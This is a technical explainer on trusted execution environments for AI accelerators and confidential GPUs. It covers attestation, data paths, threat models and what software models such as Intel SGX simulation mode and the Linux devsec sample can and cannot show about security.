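# Simulated and hardware-enforced trusted execution environments for AI accelerators: what a software prototype can show about security

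## Trusted execution environments, accelerators and software models of them

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated environment on a computer. The rest of the machine, including its operating system and its hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), should not be able to read or alter the TEE's contents. This lets someone compute on a machine without trusting its owner. Intel, AMD and Arm build TEEs into their processors. NVIDIA added them to its graphics processors (GPUs), the accelerators that run many large AI models, starting with the Hopper generation.

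A software model of a TEE is any program that reproduces the TEE's interface and rules without the hardware that enforces them. Enforcing a rule means stopping forbidden actions even when an attacker controls all other software on the machine. A software model can block a forbidden read as a chip would, but it does so with code running on an ordinary computer, whose administrator can still read the same memory with a debugger.

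### What a TEE promises

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the definition that most of the industry uses. A TEE provides "a level of assurance" that unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data in use inside it, or change the code. Unauthorised parties include other applications, the operating system and hypervisor, administrators, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access. The Consortium aims to make an attack by the owner economically or logically unviable, and states that there is no absolute security.

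The Consortium also excludes from its scope any TEE that has only a software root of trust. A root of trust is the component, usually a fused key and boot code in the chip, from which all other trust derives. The Consortium excludes these TEEs because a breach in one layer of a computer can undo the security of every layer above it, so protection has to start at the lowest layer. By that standard, a software model is not confidential computing, however faithfully it copies the rules.

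*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) distinguishes TEEs that isolate a single process, such as Intel SGX, from those that isolate a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work with the second kind, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the processor protects from the hypervisor. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both provide CVMs. *SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, surveyed 51 accelerator TEE designs and found that 42 rely heavily on a CPU TEE.

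The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold. On a confidential GPU server, the TCB includes the CPU and GPU, the firmware of both, and the operating system and GPU driver inside the CVM. It excludes the hypervisor. Reshetova and Bilbao note in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that excluding it does not presume a malicious host. Hypervisors are large programs with many places to attack, so a customer is safer not depending on one.

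### A rented GPU server

Suppose a company has trained a language model and rents a server with eight GPUs from a cloud provider to sell access to it. The company wants to keep the model's weights secret, because anyone with a copy can run the model, and its users want their prompts kept private. But the provider controls the machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) calls these parties the model owner, data owners and compute provider, and treats separating their privileges as the purpose of a confidential GPU.

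On an ordinary server, the provider can read the model and its users' data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the prompts, the generated text, the weights and the KV cache (intermediate results the model keeps for text it has already processed) as plaintext in host memory and on the links between chips. A provider with that access could also alter the weights or the answers.

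A TEE keeps the provider out, but it doesn't by itself protect users from the company, whose software runs inside the CVM and handles every prompt. *HyperTEE*, a TEE design by Bai, Li and colleagues, excludes from its threat model any secrets that the protected code itself leaks. Users who worry about this need to know which program is running as well as where it runs.

### The two adversaries and the attacks that vendors exclude

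The host adversary controls the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, but does not open or probe the hardware. Reshetova and Bilbao describe a host that chooses which firmware and kernel to load into the CVM, sends it malformed messages, and gives it a false time or poor random numbers. The physical adversary can do all of this and can also attach equipment to buses, memory or chips.

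Commercial TEEs are not designed to prevent denial of service, because the host controls the processor time, memory and network connection and can withdraw them at any time. Vendors also do not promise to withstand an attacker who opens the chip package, and the Consortium treats chip scraping and electron-microscope probes as out of scope.

Published promises conflict over attacks on the wires between chips. The Consortium counts bus monitoring as an in-scope "basic" physical attack. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes among NVIDIA's goals that interposers, devices inserted into a connection to record its traffic, should leak nothing from PCI Express or DDR memory. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer on DDR5 server memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device cost under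 $1,000 and that the researchers had extracted secret keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. These included keys that machines use to prove they are genuine, and the researchers showed how an attacker could use them to run AI workloads with no protection, defeating NVIDIA's confidential computing as well.

According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the device only reads encrypted memory, without altering it. Where that memory holds values with few possibilities, the device builds a dictionary from ciphertext back to plaintext. Intel kept its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says that the company plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. A claim of resistance to physical attack therefore means little unless it names the product and the attack.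 A customer who took the Consortium's list as a specification would credit these processors with a protection that their makers disclaim.

### The path of the data

Before the company sends its weights to the rented server, it needs evidence of what hardware and software the server is running. Attestation provides this evidence in a signed statement. The platform hashes components as they load (each hash is called a measurement) and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A verifier then compares the hashes with approved ones, called reference values. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, wants the decryption of sensitive data to be cryptographically tied to this check, but warns that mature software for doing both together is lacking.

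**CVM memory.** Once the check succeeds, the CVM receives the key and decrypts the weights into its private memory. The processor encrypts that memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, so the host adversary cannot read it. A physical adversary can record the ciphertext on the memory bus, and TEE.fail shows that this can be enough to recover secrets.

**The PCI Express link.** The weights must next cross PCI Express, the connection between a processor and its add-in cards. Devices normally fetch data by direct memory access (DMA), reading or writing memory without the CPU copying the data. The host's IOMMU hardware translates and restricts the addresses that each device can reach. The hypervisor programs the IOMMU, so the IOMMU can protect one customer's memory from another customer's device but not from the hypervisor. TDX and SEV-SNP therefore let a device reach only pages that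 the CVM has marked as shared, by default.

The GPU therefore cannot read the weights in place. The usual solution is a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in unprotected shared memory. The driver in the CVM encrypts the data and writes it to the buffer, and the GPU copies it out and decrypts it internally. The host adversary can read the buffer but finds ciphertext. If it alters or replays the contents, the GPU's authentication check fails. It can also see the size and timing of each transfer.

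The two ends get the shared key they need for this through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), which lets a device authenticate itself and agree on session keys. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the session runs between the driver in the CVM and firmware on the GPU. Authentication matters as much as secrecy here, because a host could route the victim's work to an emulated device and watch the computation, an attack that Wang and colleagues list. A CVM therefore has to detect and reject a software model of a GPU.

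A newer approach removes the staging buffer. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) is a PCI Express feature that encrypts and authenticates traffic on the link, which defeats a probe attached to the wires. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a device is assigned to a CVM, after which the device may access private memory directly. A TEE security manager (TSM), which is trusted firmware or software on the host, runs SPDM, IDE and TDISP on the CVM's behalf. *PCI/TSM* (Williams, 2025), a set of Linux kernel patches, describes TDISP as a way to extend a CVM's trust boundary to a device while the CVM is running. The CPU, GPU, firmware and drivers must all support TDISP, and any switch between the CPU and GPU must pass IDE traffic through. Asad and Grunseid's measurements on Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper, used staging buffers. So did the measurements in *The Serialized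 Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which leaves TDISP to future work.

**GPU memory.** The weights are plaintext again inside the GPU. *CloakLM* (2026) and Yin and Wang agree that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control access to their memory but do not encrypt it. The host cannot access part of this memory, which NVIDIA calls the compute protected region (CPR). Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their study measures performance and does not audit any security property. The other two accounts are more specific and are the better guide. The GPU's hardware restricts a host adversary's access, but a physical adversary who got past the package to the memory cells would find the weights unencrypted.

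A model too large for one GPU also sends data between GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves that traffic unencrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, while Blackwell encrypts it. On the Blackwell server that Yin and Wang tested, the host still runs the software that controls the NVLink switches, and the customer cannot yet verify that software or its routing tables through attestation.

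**The network card.** The answer to a prompt returns to the CVM by the same route and leaves through a network card. By default, the TEE does not protect the answer on its way to the card. Reshetova and Bilbao state that the host keeps full control of data in transit between the CVM and any device the host manages, and can read, change or replay it. The CVM therefore has to encrypt the answer for the user before sending it to the card.

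Many providers install a SmartNIC or a DPU, which are network cards with their own processors. A DPU usually also runs infrastructure software such as storage and network virtualisation. If the user's encrypted connection ends on the provider's DPU instead of in the CVM, the prompts are plaintext on a computer that the provider controls. Data can also move directly between a GPU and a network card, which large models use to span several servers. Neither of the two Blackwell studies measured these transfers, and Asad and Grunseid call them structurally harder under confidential computing.

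### From software model to production chip

Engineers can build a TEE, or an imitation of one, in several forms that resemble the finished product to different degrees. The table includes the FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Build | What is real | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain software model | The interface, the order of the messages and the rules for refusing a request | Every barrier against the owner of the machine |
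| Instruction-set or platform emulator | The firmware, kernel and drivers, which run on an imitated processor or board | The same barriers, and realistic timing |
| FPGA prototype | The logic of the design, running as circuits | The final silicon with its speed, its physical behaviour and its manufacturer's keys |
| Production chip in debug mode | The silicon, its keys and most of its protections | Whichever protections the debug mode relaxes |
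| Production chip in production mode | All the enforcement that the manufacturer designed | Independent proof that the design and the manufacture are sound |

Williams tested his Linux patches with a software model, `samples/devsec` in the kernel source. It let him run regression tests on the common code for device security while the chip makers' own parts were unfinished. Bai and colleagues built an FPGA prototype of their design, which moves the management of protected programs onto separate processor cores. On the prototype, they measured an average slowdown of 2.0% for protected programs and 1.9% for ordinary ones.

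CC-DevTools is a debug mode for NVIDIA's production chips. It keeps encryption and the staging buffers on but enables the performance counters, which full confidential mode disables because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. The data path is therefore the real one, but with a known leak. The attestation report shows which mode is active, so a verifier can reject a GPU in the wrong mode.

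The most obvious reason to build software models is that the hardware is scarce. Yin and Wang work for a company that sells confidential computing, but even they had NVIDIA's B300 server only for a limited period. They returned it before they could reproduce one of their results, and their main numbers come from single runs. An engineer waiting for a CPU, a GPU and firmware that all support TDISP may have no hardware to test on.

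Software models are also useful for testing and teaching. A tester can make a model send a corrupted message or a stale key on demand, while a working chip might never produce the fault. Students can use a model to see details that products hide. NVIDIA typically keeps its drivers proprietary, so researchers often have to reverse-engineer the details, as Wang and Oswald note. Only 12 of the 51 designs in Wang and colleagues' survey have published source code.

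Designers of new protections have the least choice about where to test them, because no chip on sale includes the new mechanism and only the manufacturer can change a commercial GPU's silicon. Anyone else with an idea for a better TEE has to try it first in software or on an FPGA.

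## Deciding which security claims need real hardware

The claim "the weights are secure" is too vague to test on either a simulator or a chip. An engineer can first split it into the property that should hold, the adversary trying to break it and the mechanism that stops that adversary. These usually determine whether the claim needs real hardware. If the adversary controls the machine the mechanism runs on, only hardware can take that control away. Otherwise, ordinary software may be enough, and the prototype may already contain the finished mechanism.

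### An example prototype

Suppose the company that plans to rent a GPU server wants to try out its design before it has the server. It builds a service that holds the key to its encrypted model weights. The service releases the key only after checking a report on the machine that asks for it, and for now that report comes from software models of a CVM, a GPU and a DPU. This is the usual attestation pattern, which *Sharing is caring* (2026) describes for Arm's CVMs. In the prototype, the exchange runs as follows:

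1. A program in the simulated CVM asks for the weights key. The service replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The simulated CVM, GPU and DPU each hash the software they have loaded and sign the hash together with the nonce. The CVM also signs a public key that it has just generated.
3. The service checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares each hash with its reference value.
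4. If every check passes, the service encrypts the weights key with the CVM's public key and sends it. Otherwise it refuses.
5. The simulated CVM decrypts the weights and passes them to the simulated GPU over an encrypted channel. The simulated DPU carries the users' encrypted prompts in and the encrypted answers out.

The service runs on a computer that the company owns. The simulated components are ordinary processes, and their signing keys are files that the engineer created. By contrast, NVIDIA burns an identity key into its H100 GPU during manufacture, and only one security processor on the GPU can reach it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together the H100's design from patents, drivers and intercepted messages.

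The table splits some of the claims that the company would like to make.

| Property | Adversary | Mechanism | Does it need hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service never releases the key for an old report | Someone who records and resends network messages | The nonce check | No, it runs on the company's own computer |
| Only a genuine GPU can sign an acceptable GPU report | Host adversary | A signing key inside the chip | Yes |
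| Nobody outside the CVM can read the weights in its memory | Host adversary | The processor's memory protection | Yes |
| The GPU rejects weights that someone altered on the way | Host adversary | Authenticated encryption | Yes, to keep the channel's keys from the host |
| The DPU never handles a plaintext prompt | The provider's software on the DPU | Encryption that ends inside the CVM | Yes, to keep the CVM's keys from the provider |
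| Nobody can recover the weights from the memory bus | Physical adversary | Memory encryption | Yes, and Intel and AMD exclude such attacks |

The nonce check is the code that the company will deploy, not a simulation, so testing it tests the real mechanism. The encryption code may also be deployed unchanged, but it protects nothing from an adversary who can read its keys.

The same security property can require real hardware against one adversary but not another. For example, authenticated encryption in plain software protects the weights from someone who can only tamper with network traffic between two machines the company controls.

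### Why passing tests do not cover the host adversary

The case against relying on a software model has five steps:

1. A software model keeps its keys and access rules in ordinary memory, and an ordinary processor executes its checks.
2. The host adversary controls all the software beneath the model. It can therefore read and write the memory and decide which instructions run.
3. It can copy the simulated GPU's signing key, or replace a check with code that always accepts.
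4. A test sends requests through the model's interface and looks at the replies. The replies are the same whether or not somebody could read the key from underneath.
5. Passing the tests is therefore no evidence of protection from the host adversary.

Improving the model's code does not help, because the second step follows from the definition of the adversary. The tests do provide evidence about a weaker adversary who can only send requests through the interface.

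Even that evidence has limits. Suppose a tester resends 10,000 old messages to the simulated GPU, and it rejects all of them. If each replay had an independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on such tests is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker who made a million attempts would still expect about 300 successes.

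The trials also have to be independent. A deterministic program gives the same answer to the same input in the same state, so repeating one replay 10,000 times from that state counts as a single trial. Suppose the model numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter and the check fails only when the counter wraps round to zero. A test that starts from zero and sends 10,000 messages covers about two millionths of the counter's range, but an attacker who knows about the flaw will target the wraparound rather than pick inputs at random.

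Rejections in simulation, however many, put no bound on the chip's failure rate. The chip's replay check is a different mechanism, built by different people, and the tester has run no trials on it.

### What a chip can inherit from a model

Some evidence can carry over from a model to a chip, under a condition that computer scientists call refinement. Let *M* be the model, *S* the silicon and *A* the adversary. A behaviour is a sequence of everything *A* does to the system and everything *A* observes in return. Let *B(M)* and *B(S)* be the sets of behaviours that the model and the silicon can produce. A property *P* is the set of acceptable behaviours.

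The model satisfies *P* if *B(M)* ⊆ *P*, meaning that everything it can do is acceptable. The silicon refines the model if *B(S)* ⊆ *B(M)*, meaning that it never does anything the model could not do. Together these give *B(S)* ⊆ *P*, so the silicon also satisfies *P*. This holds only if the refinement covers every behaviour that *A* can cause or observe. A chip that does not refine the model may still be secure, but somebody would have to examine the chip to show that.

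This works for properties that can be judged from a single behaviour, such as "the service never accepts a nonce twice". Secrecy is harder because judging it requires comparing behaviours, to check that *A* observes the same thing whatever the secret is. If the model allows a padding byte to take any value, a chip that always fills it with a byte of the key conforms to the model but leaks the key. For secrecy to carry over, the refinement must also preserve which behaviours *A* cannot tell apart. One way to do this is to compare the system with an ideal machine that is secure by construction. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) describes such a proof for a small kernel on an Arm processor.

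The events in a software model are usually messages, memory accesses and error codes. A real chip also takes time and draws power, and a voltage glitch can flip a bit in its memory. If *A* can observe or cause any of these effects, *S* has behaviours with no counterpart in *M*, so the refinement fails even if the chip is not faulty.

Small mismatches between a model and its implementation can break a security guarantee, as they did in Sancus, a small processor design with protected programs called enclaves. In its formal model, an attacker learns nothing by interrupting an enclave, because padding makes the interrupt handler start after a fixed number of clock cycles. The model also limits every instruction to six cycles. In the implementation, one instruction took seven, and the first instruction after a return from an interrupt took one cycle more than in the model. *Bridging the Gap* (2024)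 reports that these mismatches broke the padding, and attacks that failed in the model worked on the implementation. Later versions fixed the mismatches. Sancus is close to the best case for refinement because it is a small, open design with a precise model that included timing. An engineer with a simulated GPU has a much rougher model of a much larger chip and cannot see the chip's design.

An engineer can add physical events to a model, and this is sometimes worth doing. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) does this for CHERI, a processor architecture that attaches bounds and permissions to every pointer and checks them in hardware. Schreyer modified an emulator to flip chosen bits or skip a check. One or two precisely placed faults were enough for each of four attacks, including a buffer overflow and the hijacking of a program's control flow. CHERI's designers exclude physical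 attacks from their security claims, so these results don't contradict them. The emulator shows what happens after a fault but not how hard the fault would be to cause on a chip, and Schreyer treats her fault counts as lower bounds.

### Machine-checked proofs of TEE firmware

The best objection to this is that much of a real TEE is software. Firmware makes many of the memory-access decisions, and a proof about firmware can cover every possible input, while a test covers only a few. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented such a proof before any chip with the new Arm hardware existed.

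CVMs in Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) are called Realms. The hardware keeps a table of which world each 4 KB block of memory belongs to, and checks every access against it, including DMA. Firmware called the realm management monitor handles most of the rest. The hypervisor still decides how much memory a Realm gets and when it runs, but it has to send each change as a request to the monitor, which checks the request and either carries it out or returns an error.

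Li and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the monitor and the small piece of firmware beneath it, about 4,300 lines of code. They did not verify about 600 lines of start-up assembly or the cryptographic library that attestation uses. They first proved that the code refines its specification, then that the specification behaves like an ideal machine in which each Realm has its own memory and registers and can share data only in a few listed ways. The roughly 200 lines that define this ideal machine are all a reader needs to read to know what "secure" means here.

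The work found serious bugs. The firmware did not clear certain processor registers before returning to the hypervisor, so a Realm's data could leak through them. A hypervisor could also give a Realm two blocks of memory for the same address and swap one for the other, changing the Realm's data without the Realm detecting it. Another bug appeared only when the processor reordered two writes, as Arm processors may, so an emulator that executes instructions in order would not have exposed it.

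Li and colleagues' proof is evidence about the host adversary, who may send the firmware any sequence of requests, and they had it years before they could have tested a chip. Simulation can therefore provide some evidence about this adversary. The proof covers the firmware's logic, provided that the chip runs the firmware faithfully and keeps the host out of its memory. It also relies on a model of the processor, written in about 1,400 lines of Coq. If a real Arm chip behaves differently from that model, the theorem is still true of the model but may not hold for the chip. Li and colleagues exclude side channels, fault injection and physical attacks on memory.

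To estimate the speed of Realms, they adapted the firmware to an existing Arm development board that lacks the memory table and its checks. The firmware wrote the correct entries where the table would have been, but the writes had no effect. They write that the board "cannot enforce the security guarantees of Realms".

A proof also depends on the tool and on the version of the code. In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) applied a second verification tool to the monitor because a single tool may miss bugs. In slides on the work, Arm reported 23 new violations, meaning failures to meet a stated condition, which are not necessarily all exploitable. Li and colleagues verified an early prototype, and wrote in *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (2023) that the firmware was still evolving. A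 reviewer should therefore ask which version a proof covers.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has since used proof to verify the component that isolates virtual machines from one another on its commercial Graviton5 servers. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the models and proofs run to around 260,000 lines and cover all of the component's operations. In a later announcement, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi says only that the verification covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. This narrower claim is safer to rely on. Saidi also says the verification assumes, among other things, that the hardware and compiler are correct.

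Nearly every proof of this kind assumes that the hardware is correct. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which builds on the verified operating-system kernel seL4, states that the kernel's isolation depends on correct memory-management hardware, caches and interrupt controller, and that flaws like Spectre and Meltdown can violate this assumption. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the specification captures the property people wanted. *Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing* (2023) likewise assumes correct hardware, but it also identifies the minimal set of hardware features that its monitor needs. Someone building a prototype can use such a list to see which hardware features the simulation assumes work correctly.

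Extending the proofs down into the chip is difficult. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) models AMD's CVM technology from AMD's specification, so its results apply to the design as specified. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) repeats an earlier judgement that a proof for Intel SGX is infeasible, because it would have to model every processor feature that exposes registers, and any change to the processor would invalidate it. The paper instead verifies a much smaller hardware design that needs no trusted software.

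Proofs of the attestation exchange itself may help the example prototype most. *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* analyses the attestation mechanisms of Arm CCA and Intel TDX, starting from key provisioning. But the company's weights end up in a GPU, and *RealmEye* (2026) notes that CCA does not natively cover the accelerators that AI workloads rely on. Even a perfect proof of the CPU's firmware would not change the GPU and DPU rows of the table.

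### Golden models in chip design

Before a chip is manufactured, engineers routinely run the same programs on its design and on a software reference model, often called a golden model, and investigate every difference. If they trust the model enough to check the chip against it, the model may also provide some evidence about the chip.

Comparison with a golden model gives evidence that *S* refines *M*, but only for the inputs that the engineers tried and the outputs that they compared. If they compared register contents and ignored timing, a timing leak can pass every comparison. The finished chip must also match the design. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists this among the assumptions behind current TEEs, along with the assumption that nobody leaked the root of trust during manufacture. Customers also have to take the maker's word for the design,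 because commercial TEE designs are not open source.

Arm's Fast Model is a functionally accurate emulator of the processor. Li and colleagues ran their whole software stack on it and wrote that this let them demonstrate the desired security guarantees. That somewhat overstates the result, because the run shows only that the software works with the new memory checks when an emulator performs them. Their proof is what supports the guarantees. Whoever administers the computer running the Fast Model can read every simulated Realm.

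The example prototype has even less validation, since nobody at NVIDIA is comparing chips with the company's simulated GPU. Academic designs often share this problem. Graviton, a 2018 proposal for a GPU TEE, required changes to the GPU's command processor, and Gu and colleagues note that its designers could evaluate it only by emulation because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary. No chip with those changes existed, so the emulation could not be checked against one.

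### A software model inside a real TEE

Suppose the company can rent a CVM but not yet a confidential GPU. It could run the whole prototype, including the simulated GPU, inside the real CVM. The processor would protect all of the CVM's memory, so the host adversary could no longer read the simulated GPU's keys, and the second step of the argument against software models would fail.

This objection is correct as far as it goes. The prototype would have real protection from the host adversary if the CPU's design, manufacture and keys are sound. But that protection would come from the CPU, and it would no longer cover the weights once the company replaced the simulated GPU with a physical one. The weights would then leave the CVM's memory, and their safety would depend on GPU mechanisms that the prototype never exercised. *virtCCA* (2023) uses the same idea to bring a virtualised form of Arm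 CCA to TrustZone, Arm's older TEE. It provides TrustZone's isolation rather than CCA's hardware check on every memory access.

Running everything in one CVM also removes the isolation between the simulated parts, so an attacker who takes over the operating system inside the CVM can read the simulated GPU and DPU as well. This is fairly realistic for the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that the CVM on a real server has full power to configure the GPU, so a compromised CVM undermines the GPU's protection too. It is misleading for the DPU, because the DPU is the provider's own computer and the simulation would treat it as trusted.

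The key-release service would then receive a genuine report from the CVM's processor. That report could show that a particular simulator was running in a real CVM. The simulated GPU's signature would still come from a key in a file, so the service should not accept it as evidence that a GPU is present.

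## What existing software models simulate and what they leave out

A software model can report a result such as "attestation succeeded" or "the link is secure" without performing the security step behind it. An engineer can check what the model did by tracing the result back to the code that produced it. Each part of a model is real, faked or absent. A real part is code that would also run in the finished product. A faked part stands in for hardware, and either imitates the hardware's work or simply returns the expected answer. If a part is absent, any test that needs it fails or is never run.

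In the example prototype, the nonce check is real, the GPU's identity is faked, and the CVM's memory is not encrypted. The same method works on published models, even large ones, because the code behind a single result is often short.

### Intel SGX simulation mode

Intel SGX protects part of a program by placing it in a region of memory called an enclave. The processor blocks everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, from accessing that memory, and it has special instructions for building and running enclaves. Intel's software development kit also has a simulation mode for computers without these instructions. According to Intel, a program built in this mode uses libraries that simulate them.

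On real hardware, the main instructions do the following:

1. ECREATE sets up an empty enclave.
2. EADD adds pages of code and data, and EEXTEND adds their contents to a running hash, which becomes the enclave's measurement.
3. EINIT completes the enclave so that it can run.
4. From inside the enclave, EREPORT produces a report that includes the measurement, EGETKEY derives secret keys, and EEXIT returns to the program outside.

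Intel divides the simulation between two libraries. One runs outside the enclave and simulates the instructions that build and remove it. The other runs inside and simulates EREPORT, EGETKEY and EEXIT.

A simulated enclave runs the program's actual code and performs real cryptography. Intel's build settings for Windows replace the libraries that manage enclaves with simulated versions but link an ordinary cryptography library, so a simulated enclave that encrypts a file produces real ciphertext. The key is the weak point, because EGETKEY on a real processor derives keys from a secret inside the chip, and the simulated version has no such secret. The host adversary can also read the key, as in any software model. Intel states that a program in simulation mode has none of SGX's hardware protection.

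Simulation mode also lacks some ordinary behaviour. A program can register its own handler for exceptions, such as a division by zero, but the enclave can't catch them when they occur. An engineer who checks only that the registration succeeded would not notice that exception handling doesn't work.

A build's name doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. In Intel's kit for Visual Studio, the "Simulation" profile produces a debug build. In the kit for Eclipse, "SGX Simulation" produces a non-debug build, which has no more hardware protection than the debug one. Names can also mislead on real hardware. Intel's text describes pre-release enclaves as starting in debug mode, but its tables list them as non-debug.

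Intel's debugger can inspect a debug enclave, but the debug and production versions can have the same measurement because the hash does not cover the debug setting. A verifier therefore has to check that setting in the report as well as the measurement.

### A sample program that always passes attestation

Intel's kit includes a sample program, RemoteAttestation, that demonstrates how a remote party verifies an enclave. Intel describes a developer who ran it in simulation mode and was puzzled to see the message "Remote attestation success!", because attestation is supposed to fail in that mode.

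In a real deployment, the enclave sends its evidence to a service provider, the party that holds the secrets. The provider forwards the evidence to Intel's attestation service, which checks that it came from a genuine SGX processor. The sample never contacts Intel's service, and instead uses code in one of its source files that imitates the service and always returns success.

The message shows that the parts of the program can exchange data and that the provider can handle a positive answer. It is not evidence about the processor, because it also appears on a machine without SGX.

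Intel offers another program, `sgx-ra-sample`, that does contact the real service, and it fails in simulation mode. Intel says this is because the simulated enclave lacks the hardware protections. The protocol requires evidence signed with a key that Intel provides to genuine processors, and the simulator doesn't have one.

A reviewer can test any attestation demonstration for this fault by corrupting the signature or changing the measurement. If the demonstration still reports success, its verifier is a stand-in. The example prototype should pass this test because it uses the key-release service that the company will deploy. If the company replaced that service with a stub to get a demonstration working, the prototype would have the same problem as Intel's sample.

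### The Linux devsec sample

Linux needs new code to set up encrypted PCI Express links and, later, to assign devices to CVMs. On real hardware, the TSM's messages reach the device through a mailbox, a small set of registers where the host writes requests and reads replies.

*samples/devsec*, by Williams, imitates just enough of this hardware to run the Linux code. The July 2025 version has about 1,000 lines. One kernel module, `devsec_bus`, emulates a root port (the host's end of a link) and an attached device. Another, `devsec_tsm`, takes the place of the TSM. Williams writes that the module responds "as if it successfully exercised" each security message.

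An administrator can load the two modules in either order, which reflects how real TSMs differ. AMD's is firmware that Linux discovers as a PCI device, while Intel's is software running on the host's processor.

The emulated device is mostly a 4 KB array representing its configuration registers, which an operating system reads to learn what a device can do. The module fills the array with values that indicate support for link encryption and TEEs, but it implements neither. Linux then runs its normal discovery code on the array and logs that it has detected both features.

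#### How the link becomes "secure"

PCI Express calls each encrypted connection across a link a stream. Every stream has a control register, which includes an enable bit, and a status register, which shows whether the stream is secure. In the emulated device, the code that connects the two amounts to this:

```
when the host writes a value to the control register:
    control = value
    if the enable bit in value is 1:
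        status = SECURE
    else:
        status = INSECURE
```

The "secure" status therefore depends on a single bit that the host wrote. The emulated device has no key and no cipher, and a host that skipped every earlier step would get the same status. The module emulates configuration registers but not data transfer, so it also has no traffic to encrypt.

The mailbox is almost as limited. It handles only discovery requests, which the host uses to find out which protocols the mailbox supports. The reply lists component measurement and authentication (CMA), the PCI Express feature that uses SPDM to check a device's identity, but if the host then sends an authentication request, the mailbox returns an error. The code includes the comment "just indicate support for CMA". The device also declares support for the protocol that manages link-encryption keys, but the mailbox can't process those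 messages either.

This device's list of supported features indicates that it can perform authentication, but it can't. An engineer has to send a real authentication request to discover this.

#### What happens when Linux connects the device

Linux has a "connect" operation that asks a TSM to authenticate a device and encrypt its link. Williams's sample driver carries it out in these steps:

1. It reserves a stream number, and returns an error if every number is in use.
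2. It calls the kernel's shared code to allocate and register a stream between the root port and the device.
3. It calls the shared code again to write the stream's settings to both ends.
4. It registers the stream with the TSM part of the kernel, sets the enable bit on the device and returns success.

The driver never opens an SPDM session, checks a certificate or exchanges a key. According to its comments, it models a TSM that has already handled enabling the stream.

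However, the shared kernel code in these steps is real, and the sample exists to test it. Chip makers' drivers can use the same functions. If one of these functions failed to release a stream, repeated connections could use up the available stream numbers, and the sample could expose the bug without special hardware. Williams describes the driver as both a simple integration test and a template for chip makers' drivers. The template works without the missing security steps, so anyone who builds on it has to add them.

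#### Regression tests and the merged code

In August 2025, Williams reported a basic smoke test for the sample that loaded and unloaded the modules and connected and disconnected the device. By October, Williams had a regression test for an updated sample that emulated a device with several functions and had simple support for binding a device to a CVM.

A few weeks earlier, Williams had posted the host-side functions for binding a device and for relaying a CVM's requests to the TSM, and noted that the sample did not exercise them at the time. The claim "It passes the devsec tests" is therefore vague unless it specifies the version of the sample and the operations tested.

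Williams has written a second sample driver for the CVM's side of the process. A CVM needs to lock a device's configuration before accepting the device, so that the host cannot change the configuration afterwards. With both drivers loaded, the user chooses "connect" to select the host's side or "lock" to select the CVM's side.

The code that the sample tests is now part of Linux. In October 2025, Williams moved the sample itself from the main set of patches to a follow-on set, but kept it on a development branch. The *History log of /linux/drivers/pci/tsm.c* shows that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, merged the core code on 6 December 2025 for Linux 6.19. The merge summary lists the shared code, a driver for AMD's TSM and early support for TDISP, but not the sample. The development branch is therefore the first place to look for an engineer who wants to run it.

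The AMD driver, by comparison, has AMD's firmware set up the link's encryption, so the shared code now has to work with a TSM that installs real keys. According to Williams's summary, the host's copy of Linux must not supply the keys itself, because the host is outside the CVM's trust boundary. The devsec sample has no such boundary, because the host's copy of Linux contains the TSM, the device and the link.

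*coco/TSM* (Kumar K.V, 2026) proposes Linux patches, written for real enforcement, that let an Arm CVM accept a device under TDISP. The CVM receives the device's certificates, measurements and configuration report from the untrusted host. It compares them with hashes from the realm management monitor, the trusted firmware that Li and colleagues verified in an earlier version. It also checks the addresses the host has mapped for the device, and enables DMA only after attestation succeeds.

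In these patches, whether a device is "accepted" depends on several comparisons that can fail. This gives a CVM running them a basis for rejecting a false device, whereas the devsec host driver would connect one without requesting its certificate. The patches are still a proposal, however, and can be no more trustworthy than the monitor that supplies the hashes.

### Emulating the SPDM exchange

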